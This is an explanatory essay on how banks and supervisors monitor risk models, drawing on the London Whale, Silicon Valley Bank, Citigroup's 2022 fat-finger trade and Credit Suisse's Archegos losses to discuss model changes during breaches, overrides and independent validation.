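# What bank supervisors' model failure cases reveal about monitoring deployed AI behaviour

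## What is a bank model, and who checks that it still works?

A bank model is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate people act on, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a trading desk might lose tomorrow. Banks have used such models for decades, and supervisors, the public authorities that inspect banks, have had to work out how to check them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, published examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026 in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Some bank models failed badly, and supervisors, legislators and the banks themselves published accounts of how. Those accounts interest people who monitor advanced AI systems because their task is broadly similar. They have to notice when a system that is already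 in use, and whose outputs have consequences, goes wrong.

Four uses give an idea of the range.

- **Credit decisions.** A person applies for a $10,000 loan. The model takes the applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates a 3% chance of default within a year. The bank lends to anyone below 5%.
- **Market-risk limits.** A common measure is value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million is a forecast that the desk will lose less than $10 million on 99 trading days out of 100. If the desk's limit is $12 million and the estimate rises to $13 million, the traders must cut their positions or get permission to keep them.
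- **Capital.** Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and supervisors let some banks calculate the amount with their own models. Take a $200,000 mortgage with a 2% chance of default and a loss of 25% of the balance if default comes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $200,000, or $1,000, and the same inputs feed the formula for the capital held against worse outcomes. A default estimate that is too low leaves the bank with too thin a cushion on every loan of that kind.
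- **Transaction monitoring.** This is automated screening of payments for signs of money laundering or other crime. A customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days running, just under the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions. The system raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to tell the authorities.

The four differ in how soon a bank finds out about a mistake. It sees trading losses daily and loan defaults within a year or two, but it may never find out which money launderers it missed.

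### One credit model from design to retirement

The joint US guidance of 2011 is the fullest official description of how a bank should manage a model. A later edition, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. It covers model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Even a sound model can cause harm if a bank uses it in a market or on a product it wasn't designed for.

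Suppose a bank wants a model to score applications for personal loans. The developer, usually a statistician at the bank or at a vendor, first writes down what the model is for, then chooses the data and the method. If all the past loans went to branch customers and the bank now plans to lend online, the data don't represent the new borrowers, and the developer should record this where users will see it. The developer also tests the model with extreme inputs and under unusual conditions to find where it stops working.

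The next step is validation, a critical test of whether the model is sound and works as intended. Validators should have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. They review the choice of data and variables, compare alternatives and vary the inputs. If a slightly lower income raises the estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with serious defects, or should tightly restrict its use, until the defects are fixed. If there is too little data to test the model properly, the bank should tell users and senior managers. At large banks, a committee of senior managers typically gives the final approval.

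Once the model is live, loan officers become its users. Sometimes they set its answer aside, which is called an override. Users' criticism of the model is useful but lopsided. According to the FDIC text, they are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. For example, a branch manager with a lending target will complain about a score that turns away good customers but may well keep quiet about one that lets bad customers in.

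So the bank also needs ongoing monitoring, which means regularly checking that the model still performs as expected when data, customers or markets change. In the 2011 guidance, this starts on the first day of use. It includes making sure that the input data are complete and accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that a log captures every change. Staff also compare the model's scores with an outside benchmark, such as credit bureau data, and track how often and why people override the model. If overrides are frequent, or consistently turn out better than the model, the model often needs rebuilding.

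Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Backtesting is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developer did not use to build the model, over the same horizon as the forecast. The loan model forecasts a year ahead, so a full backtest of the first loans has to wait at least a year, even if the error was present at launch. The agencies therefore asked banks to supplement long-horizon tests with checks over shorter periods. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and this gap is harder to fill.

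Market-risk models get faster feedback, but a year of it doesn't reliably distinguish a correct model from a faulty one. If a 99% VaR model is correct, losses should exceed its estimate on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. Treating the days as independent, a correct model will still produce five or more such exceptions in about 11% of years. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should, will produce fewer than five in about 44% of years. A bank that investigates only at the fifth exception will miss the faulty model in those years, and will sometimes investigate a correct one. This is one reason the 2011 guidance has banks look at more than the number of exceptions, including whether they cluster.

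When monitoring reveals a weakness, the bank can add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the output (say, adding one percentage point to every default estimate during a recession), or change the model itself. After a material change, the model must be validated again. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also recommends running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it is not ready to replace the old one. Banks eventually retire their models, and in its cover letter to the guidance, the Federal Reserve asked them to keep recently retired models in their inventories alongside those in use and in development.

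The bank's internal auditors and the supervisor's examiners also oversee this process. The auditors assess whether the whole arrangement works, including whether validations happen and whether anyone acts on them. The examiners focus largely on the bank's own checks, because the bank is responsible for its models.

The agencies treat "effective challenge" as the principle behind all this, meaning criticism by informed and objective people that leads to changes. Under the 2011 guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive to object if their pay depends on the launch date, and lacks the competence if they cannot follow the mathematics. Influence is the easiest to overlook, because a validator without it can still produce excellent reports that change nothing. The FDIC text's practical test of influence is whether the bank can point to actual cases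 in which validation changed a model or its use.

### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the 2011 guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models.

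The agencies' 2026 definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, even when the inputs were expert judgement. The 2026 definition requires the method to be "complex" and drops the word "mathematical". The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI, simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The 2011 text had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. A transaction-monitoring system that uses fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, may no longer count as a model, even if the bank relies on it heavily.

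The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation: conceptual soundness (the review of design and data), outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It drops much of the detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists several omissions, including the passages on value-at-risk (VaR) backtesting, verifying computer code and analysing overrides. The guidance also drops the annual review, and how often a bank reviews a model now depends on the model. A bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided it gives closer attention to the model's limits.

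The agencies also changed their emphasis on independence, and now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This is partly right, because a separate reporting line does little good if the validators lack the skill to do the job, and the 2011 text already stated that independence is not an end in itself. But an outsider needs much longer to judge rigour than to check a reporting line, because that means redoing much of the validation.

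SR 26-2 drew most notice for its statement that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it will bring no supervisory criticism. The FDIC's covering letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. That wording is closer to the legal position, because a footnote in SR 26-2 keeps supervisors' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

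That power has become narrower. Since 2 November 2026, a rule from the OCC and the FDIC (Federal Register, 2026) has treated a practice as unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and also has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. If a bank never backtests a model but the model happens to be accurate, examiners probably have little to act on. Opponents of the rule told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as non-binding observations. Who is right depends partly on how often poor checks come before large losses.

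The British approach has changed less. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in SS1/23, its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. They apply to firms permitted to calculate regulatory capital with their own models, and to every type of model that informs those firms' business decisions, including vendor models. Each firm must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which SR 26-2 does not require. Firms do not have to meet the principles to get a capital model approved, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) gives newly approved firms twelve months to comply.

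### How a failure becomes public

Most weaknesses that examiners find are never made public. US examiners usually record them as "matters requiring attention", supervisory findings that the bank must fix and that both sides normally keep confidential. The OCC's manual for writing these findings, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), was an internal document until August 2026. It requires examiners to describe the concern, its root cause, its likely consequences, the correction they expect and the bank's commitment to make it, and to record whether the bank found the problem first. A full set of these findings would reveal much about who catches model failures and how. Outsiders see only the few quoted in a later order, inquiry or review, and even those record only what examiners told the bank, so they don't establish what it then did.

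If the bank does not fix the problem, the supervisor can escalate to an enforcement action. Milder actions, such as a memorandum of understanding, usually stay unpublished. Formal orders are generally public, and the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) directs staff to include the facts and the legal basis in every public one. An order is therefore good evidence of what the supervisor concluded and required the bank to do, but weaker evidence of what caused the problem. Many are consent orders, which the bank's board agrees to without a trial and often without admitting the findings. The drafters also need only enough facts to support the legal charge, so if an order doesn't mention when a fault began or who first noticed it, readers can't infer anything from the omission.

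British regulators publish a notice when they fine a firm, and firms usually settle in return for a smaller penalty. These notices tend to give a fuller chronology than American orders, with dates, volumes and the warnings that managers received, because the regulator has to justify the size of the fine. However, the two sides negotiate the wording, no tribunal has tested it, and the regulator selects the facts that bear on the rules it says the firm broke.

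Parliamentary and congressional inquiries can obtain internal emails and question executives in public. They are the best source for what particular people knew and when. Regulators' documents often obscure this by naming only the firm. However, legislators choose their subjects for political reasons, and their interpretation of a technical dispute is less reliable than the emails they publish.

Some banks also publish their own post-mortems. The bank has the best access to the code, staff and records, and its report may be the only detailed source on how a failure happened. But the bank also decides what the report covers, usually with lawsuits pending. Admissions that hurt the bank are therefore more credible than passages that clear its senior managers, and a post-mortem alone cannot settle whether the fault lay with one team or with the people who supervised it.

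## What happens when a bank answers a breached limit by changing the model?

In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase breached its risk limit. Later that month the bank switched to a new risk model and the unit's measured risk fell by half, although the unit had not cut its positions. Its traders kept adding to them until late March, and the enlarged portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology companies, similarly changed an assumption in its interest-rate model instead of reducing the risk, and it failed eleven months later.

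### The breach and the new model

The unit was JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of its $350 billion portfolio was in safe bonds, but a London team also traded credit default swaps. These contracts work much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. The "credit spread" is roughly the premium as a percentage of the debt insured, and it rises when investors worry more about default.

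The book was meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers got into trouble. In December 2011 senior management told the CIO to shrink it, so that the bank would need less capital under new rules. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes how hard it was to reconcile this order with the traders' other instructions, which were to keep trading costs down and still profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt. So the traders bought more insurance on risky companies and paid for part of it by selling insurance on safer ones. The book's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, and other traders began to call the man behind the orders the "London Whale".

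The limit breached in January was on value-at-risk (VaR). A typical VaR model applies past changes in market prices to today's positions and estimates the loss that only the worst days would exceed. JPMorgan used a 95% VaR, so losses should exceed a correct model's estimate on about one trading day in 20. The CIO exceeded its own VaR limit on four consecutive days and pushed the whole bank over its firm-wide limit too.

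The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the bank's response from internal emails in a March 2013 report. The chief executive and the chief risk officer raised the firm-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until 31 January. Meanwhile, CIO staff pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve a new VaR model and told senior managers to expect a much lower figure from it. The bank began using the new model on 30 January, and the CIO's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

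JPMorgan's internal Task Force reported in early 2013 that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before, and the employee who ran it day to day reported to that developer. The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the CIO, approved the model after only limited backtesting, and the OCC had not approved it.

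In April JPMorgan told investors that the CIO's average first-quarter VaR was $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the method. On 10 May it withdrew the new model, went back to the old one and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

### An error that halves every price change

The Task Force also found an arithmetic error. The model estimated volatility from the relative change in certain market rates from one day to the next. The developer meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by the average of the two, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

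If a credit spread moves from 100 to 110 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the average of the two values is 105 and their sum is 210.

- Intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%
- Actual: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halves every change and therefore halves volatility, which is the typical size of those changes. Suppose a position loses $10 million whenever spreads widen by 1% of their level, and spreads typically move by 3% a day. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 95% VaR is 1.645 × 3 × $10 million, or about $49 million. With the faulty formula, the typical move appears to be 1.5% and the VaR is about $25 million.

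The real spreadsheet applied the formula to correlations and to hazard rates, which are estimates of how likely a company is to default in the near future. The example applies almost unchanged to hazard rates, because a hazard rate moves roughly in proportion to the spread.

CIO staff had predicted a large fall in VaR before the model went live, which suggests that much of the fall came from the model's design. The spreadsheet error would halve volatility, and VaR did fall by half, but the Task Force did not establish when the error got into the calculation or whether it affected every instrument. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), typical of the coverage at the time, gives the spreadsheet a prominent part in the story.

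The Task Force concluded that the error probably lowered VaR overall but could not work out by how much. The book held large positions that were supposed to offset each other, and in such a book the same error can raise measured risk. For example, suppose the book loses $10 million when one index widens by 1% and gains $9 million when another does the same. If both widen together, the net loss is $1 million. If the faulty formula halves the changes in the second index only, the apparent loss is $5.5 million. The spreadsheet therefore illustrates well what a rushed validation misses, but it is a poor explanation of the whole episode. That explanation is also convenient for a bank, because a mistyped formula reflects badly on fewer people than a decision to change the model in the middle of a breach.

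### The warnings that were right

VaR was only one of the CIO's risk measures, and most of the others were giving warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisories (thresholds that call for discussion but don't bind) between January and April 2012, or about four per trading day. A limit that stays broken for a month adds a breach to the count every day, so these were not 330 separate pieces of evidence. But they came from several different measures, which makes them harder to blame on one bad model. By mid-April, the book's sensitivity to very small spread changes was more than 1,000% over its limit. CIO managers considered this a poor measure for this kind of portfolio and wanted to replace it.

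The most striking warning came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which banks calculate for capital purposes. It estimates the loss that a credit-trading book should exceed in only one year in 1,000. In February the estimate was $6.3 billion. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the numbers as "garbage" because they were two to three times what the unit had seen before. A modelling specialist elsewhere in the bank investigated and attributed the increase to some $33 billion of new positions.

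The final loss came within 2% of that figure, which many accounts of the case wrongly treat as a prediction that came true. The figure was an estimate of an extreme outcome, and if it had been accurate, a loss of this size would have had about a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. Either JPMorgan was extremely unlucky or this measure understated the risk as well. The measure was still valuable because it rose when the positions grew, while the new VaR model was giving much lower figures, so someone who doubted its level could still have asked why it had risen.

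### What stopped the trading

The trading finally stopped because of a much cruder measure. The CIO also had a limit on how much the portfolio would lose if every credit spread widened by a tenth of its current level, for example from 2.00% to 2.20%. The portfolio broke this limit on 22 March. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, found out the next day and ordered the traders to stop. According to Zeissler and colleagues, this was the only risk limit that CIO management heeded.

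The record doesn't settle why this limit led to the halt, though its simplicity may have helped. The limit involves no estimate of volatility or correlation and no choice of historical period, so anyone who wants to dispute the result has to dispute the positions or their prices. It was also much slower than the other measures. The VaR breach came more than two months earlier, and the book had roughly tripled by the time of the halt.

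The losses continued after the bank stopped making new trades. The portfolio had lost just over $1 billion by 13 April, so most of the $6.2 billion loss came later, while the bank was trying to exit its positions. By then competitors knew what it held and traded against it. The faulty risk measure was expensive mainly because it gave the traders time to build a position they could not sell.

The prices were wrong too. Credit derivatives don't trade on an exchange, so their holder must estimate their value, and many firms use the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling quotes. As losses mounted from January onwards, the traders valued their largest positions at whichever end of that range made the losses look smaller. The CIO's own Valuation Control Group reviewed the results, but neither it nor the bank's controller objected.

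The other parties to the trades exposed the problem. Each side of such a contract has to hand over collateral as the contract's value changes, and in the spring several firms, which had their own valuations and money at stake, disputed JPMorgan's figures. The bank's Task Force then went through the traders' emails and recorded calls and found evidence that the traders had not valued the trades in good faith. On 13 July JPMorgan cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

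### Silicon Valley Bank lengthens its deposits

SVB's trouble developed more slowly and involved simpler modelling. When interest rates were low, the bank took in a large volume of deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. The depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

Banks measure this mismatch by estimating how much their "economic value of equity", the value of assets minus the value of liabilities, would change if interest rates moved. The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its deposits will stay. A deposit that stays for years at a low rate becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because replacing it would cost more. So the longer the bank assumes deposits will stay, the more they appear to offset losses on the bonds.

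A hypothetical bank has $100 billion in assets, $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion in equity. Its assets lose 5% of their value, or $5 billion, if rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed sensitivity of deposits | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity value | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per point | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion | 32% |
| 4% per point | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |

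If the limit is 20%, the bank is in breach on the upper row and compliant on the lower one, even though it hasn't sold any bonds.

According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of SVB's failure, the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about the duration of deposits, which resolved the breach without reducing the risk. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. The Federal Reserve's detailed chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, attributes this to management's focus on short-term risk measures and profitability.

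SVB treated its liquidity tests in much the same way. Federal Reserve rules required it to estimate every quarter how much cash would leave under stress overnight and over 30 days, 90 days and a year, and to hold enough liquid assets to cover the 30-day outflow. The bank failed its own tests. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, it then switched to less conservative assumptions, which reduced the measured shortfall. On 9 March 2023, a day after SVB announced a plan to repair its balance sheet, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, close to a quarter of its deposits at the end of 2022.

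The Federal Reserve was reviewing the failure of a bank it had supervised, so it had some reason to stress the bank's mistakes. But it was also blunt about its own examiners, who were late to lower SVB's good ratings. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also faulted management for ignoring early signs of market risk and removing the hedges.

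In fairness to SVB's managers, a limit that a bank breaches on and off for five years without a loss starts to look like a false alarm. Rates were low or falling for much of that time, and the bonds did fine. The measure estimated what would happen if rates rose, and that wasn't tested until 2022. The breach was already there before then. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* refers to an internal supervisory report for the last quarter of 2021 that showed SVB over its limit on economic value.

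### What if the old model really was too conservative?

Both banks could defend the change on technical grounds. CIO staff believed that the old VaR model overstated their portfolio's risk, and they had begun work on a replacement in 2011, before the breach. SVB could cite a study of its deposits. Models do sometimes overstate risk, and banks need to be able to correct them when that happens. JPMorgan kept changing its model after the scandal. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reports that by April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth model for this portfolio since January 2012. The bank made the latest change to match the method its investment bank used for similar products, which may well have been a sound reason.

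A model change that lowers measured risk during a breach is suspicious, but not necessarily wrong. The claim that a VaR model's figures are twice as high as they should be is quite easy to test. Suppose a new 95% model gives half the old figure for the same positions, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

| If the truth is that... | Days in 250 with a loss above the old VaR | Days in 250 with a loss above the new VaR |
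|---|---|---|
| the old model was right | 12 or 13 | about 51 |
| the old model was twice too high | almost none (one every eight years) | 12 or 13 |

Real losses have fatter tails than a bell curve, which would shift these numbers, but the gap is so wide that 60 trading days would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, with about 12 losses above the new VaR in one and three in the other. The CIO could have avoided even that wait by calculating what its January positions would have gained or lost on each day of the previous year. The Model Review Group did not insist on this backtesting.

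Comparing the model with actual daily results is reliable only if those results are accurate, and from January the traders were understating their losses. Had the bank relied on the reported numbers, the new model would have looked better than it was. The hypothetical test on past market prices would have been less exposed to this problem, because it used prices from 2011 rather than the ones the traders were then struggling with.

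On 10 April, a few days after the first press reports about the Whale, the portfolio lost about $400 million in a day, which was six times the average VaR under the new model and three times the average under the old one. Both models relied on past price movements, and neither could allow for a position so large that its owner's difficulties would move the market. The old model was less wrong, and its warning came at a useful time, but the losses don't show that it measured the risk correctly.

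SVB could not backtest its assumption in the same way because it lacked the necessary history. Its deposits had roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, so most of the money had never been through a period of rising rates. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the change poorly supported for this reason, and because rising rates normally make deposits leave sooner. With so little data, the bank would have been wiser to show the result under several assumptions and keep the limit tied to a cautious one while it watched what depositors did. During 2022 its deposits that paid no interest, which are worth most to a bank when rates rise, shrank by more than a third, which was strong evidence against the new assumption.

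Removing the hedges would make sense both for managers who sincerely believed that the deposits would stay and for managers who just wanted a better number. Model changes are generally hard to judge by motive because outsiders can rarely prove bad faith, and a sincere mistake causes the same losses anyway.

Two other kinds of evidence are easier to collect. The first is whether anybody wrote down the flaw before the limit was under pressure, and JPMorgan does better on this than SVB. The second is what happened to earlier proposals to change the model. If a bank's models overstate risk about as often as they understate it, the chance that six corrections in a row all reduce measured risk is about one in 64. This calculation is rough because banks don't correct errors at random, but a long one-sided run would suggest that staff look harder for mistakes that hurt them. Any bank that logs its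 model changes, and the effect of each on the same portfolio, can check this in an afternoon.

It also matters whether the bank adjusts the limit when it changes the model, because it set the limit using the old model's figures. If a bank with a VaR limit of $100 million adopts a model that gives half the figure for the same positions, leaving the limit unchanged lets traders double their positions. A bank that only wants a more accurate measure can cut the limit to $50 million on the same day. Someone with the authority to increase the bank's risk should decide separately whether to do so.

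### Keeping the measure away from the people it measures

The usual rule is that those being measured should not control the measure. The London case shows that this rule has to cover more than developing and running the model. CIO staff did both, but they also supplied the prices anyone would have used to test it and influenced how quickly the reviewers worked. The Model Review Group was formally independent, but it was reviewing a model that a powerful unit wanted by the end of the month. The people who did catch the false prices worked at other firms, had their own data and had no reason to care about the CIO's deadline.

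A strict version of the rule could lead a bank to ignore correct complaints about a model, which would make its measures worse. Traders know their positions better than any reviewer, and treasury staff know their depositors, so some of their complaints will be correct. They should be free to point out flaws and propose changes, as long as other people run the model, check the data and decide whether to accept the changes.

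While a limit is in breach, the bank should keep applying it with the model that registered the breach and run the proposed model alongside, as the 2011 US guidance already recommended for material changes. If the old model is badly wrong, the bank will lose some business for a few weeks. It can avoid that loss by granting a temporary exception, as JPMorgan's leaders did in January 2012 when they raised the firm-wide limit. An exception records who approved it and when it expires, and the original measurement stays visible. Once JPMorgan's new model replaced the old one on 30 January, the bank no longer registered a breach, so no one had to decide whether to extend or refuse an exception.

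## What happens when nobody reviews the overrides?

JPMorgan and SVB changed their models when a limit constrained them. More often, staff leave the model alone and disregard its output. In London in 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past a list of 711 warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. At Credit Suisse, managers tolerated a client's breach of its risk limits for most of a year, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion when the client collapsed.

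Overrides come in three kinds.

- **Dismissing a warning** takes one person a second or two and may leave no trace.
- **Granting an exception to a limit** usually needs a manager or a committee, and the exception can last for months.
- **Replacing a model's decision** happens one case at a time, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model declined. The loan later defaults or doesn't, so the bank can eventually find out who was right.

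If traders override 99 warnings out of 100, they may be careless, or those 99 warnings may be false. An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the model may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at what happened after the overrides, as the 2011 US guidance recommended.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader on Citigroup's London Delta One desk wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's order. The order screen had separate boxes for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

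The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which stop an order whatever the trader does, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees conduct in British markets, traces what happened to the basket.

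| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket and the soft warnings stopped none of it, but the hard blocks were badly set. The main one cancelled any order above $2 billion in a single stock. The average order in the trader's intended basket was about $166,000, so an order could be 10,000 times too large and still pass.

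Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. London had only a soft warning for baskets above $100 million. The order triggered that warning, but because of the missing price feed, the message showed only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list.

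The trader clicked "OK" on the pop-up with the long list, and then on a second box that was short and correctly gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. Both regulators criticised the pop-up's design, but better design would probably help less than they suggest if traders are already used to clicking through warnings. There is some evidence of this habit. In November 2020 a trader on a Delta One desk closed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often saw it because of data problems.

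In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that managers in its European share-trading business did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The audit covered other desks, but it named the system the trader used in 2022 among others. The auditors warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market. Reviewing overrides the next morning could not have stopped the trade on 2 May, but Citigroup could have learned from such reviews, well before then, that the soft warnings weren't working and that London needed the New York block.

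The trader caught the mistake eleven minutes after the pop-up, when a separate risk screen showed a position of $800 million in one direction instead of about $1 billion in the other. The live monitoring staff had received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines.

A hard block is also closer to a soft warning if traders can reset the limit themselves. On another Citigroup desk, traders changed the maximum order size in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the total makes the problem look worse than it was.

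### Credit Suisse and the client over its limit

Unlike the Citigroup trader, who had seconds to decide, Credit Suisse had a year. Its client, Archegos Capital Management, invested one family's fortune. Archegos used swaps, contracts that pay out when share prices rise and cost money when they fall. The swaps let it take positions many times larger than its margin, the collateral that protects the bank if a client cannot pay.

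The bank's main measure was "potential exposure", an estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most it could lose if Archegos defaulted, after counting the margin. The bank also ran stress tests to estimate the loss in a market crash. A special committee of its board commissioned a report on the affair, Credit Suisse (2021), which describes what the bank did as these figures rose.

| Date | Measured risk | Response |
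|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million against a $20 million limit | Risk staff asked the business if it was comfortable with the margin, and it was |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of $528 million, and a stress loss of more than three times its limit | The bank switched to a milder stress test, which Archegos also failed |
| September 2020 | Still over both limits | A new oversight committee agreed to revisit the client "at a future meeting" |
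| October 2020 | $799 million on a London subsidiary's own stress test, against a $400 million limit | Managers raised the limit to $900 million for two months, then extended it |
| February 2021 | Lower credit rating for Archegos | Managers raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Positions of about $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's | The committee asked for new margin terms within weeks or, failing that, another $250 million |

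Archegos defaulted on 26 March. In the two weeks before that, the bank had paid it $2.4 billion of surplus margin.

Staff discounted the potential exposure figures because the bank had changed the model behind them in January 2020, and some of the large numbers it produced turned out to be data errors. This was a better reason than JPMorgan's risk manager had for dismissing a measure as "garbage", but it had the same result. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the bank confirmed in February 2021 that the model was accurate. For the year or so it took to settle the question, staff treated a doubtful breach much as if it were no breach. The doubts about the model only partly excuse this, because the stress test, which staff trusted more, pointed the same way.

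The temporary increase in October weakens the case for using exceptions instead of model changes. It had a named approver and an expiry date, as a good exception should, but when it expired the bank hadn't reduced the risk, and the approver extended it without conditions. The London credit team had noted that the positions would take several days to sell, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that this reached the approver. An expiry date does little unless the bank has decided beforehand what will happen then, such as barring the client from adding to its positions.

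The oversight committee had the opposite problem. It discussed the client but decided almost nothing. At its first meeting on Archegos it set no deadline, and it didn't return to the subject for more than five months. One member later said it had no "teeth". In March it suggested $250 million in extra margin, less than a fifth of what the bank had proposed to Archegos two weeks earlier.

Managers at Credit Suisse had arguments for patience. Archegos had never missed a margin call, even in the market panic of March 2020, and the bank could end the swaps on any day. The bank also feared losing the client, although Archegos had brought in only about $16 million of revenue in 2020 and the eventual loss was more than 340 times that. The right to end the swaps gave the bank little protection because it was reluctant to use it. Technology wasn't the main obstacle to changing the margin terms, since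 Credit Suisse had moved four clients to terms that adjust automatically to risk before the default and moved 195 in the 90 days afterwards.

The bank's report concludes that nobody acted fraudulently or with ill intent, but this conclusion is less convincing than its admissions about the ignored limits. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve Board (2023) announced a fine of $268.5 million and the British regulator announced one of £87 million. In *Archegos* (2023), the Swiss regulator FINMA announced that it had closed its case against the bank and opened one against a former manager.

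### Exceptions that never reach a log

Archegos was one case among many. In October 2020 Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in its trading business. The 180 caused by new trades or changes in collateral were 47 days old on average, and the 824 caused by market movements were 100 days old on average. The bank had set no timetable for fixing them.

When a thousand breaches are open at once, some of the limits or some of the model's figures are probably wrong. Staff who see that most breaches lead to nothing will reasonably stop worrying about each one. Nobody had checked which breaches came from bad limits and which from bad risks, so the bank missed the chance to use the override count to fix its model.

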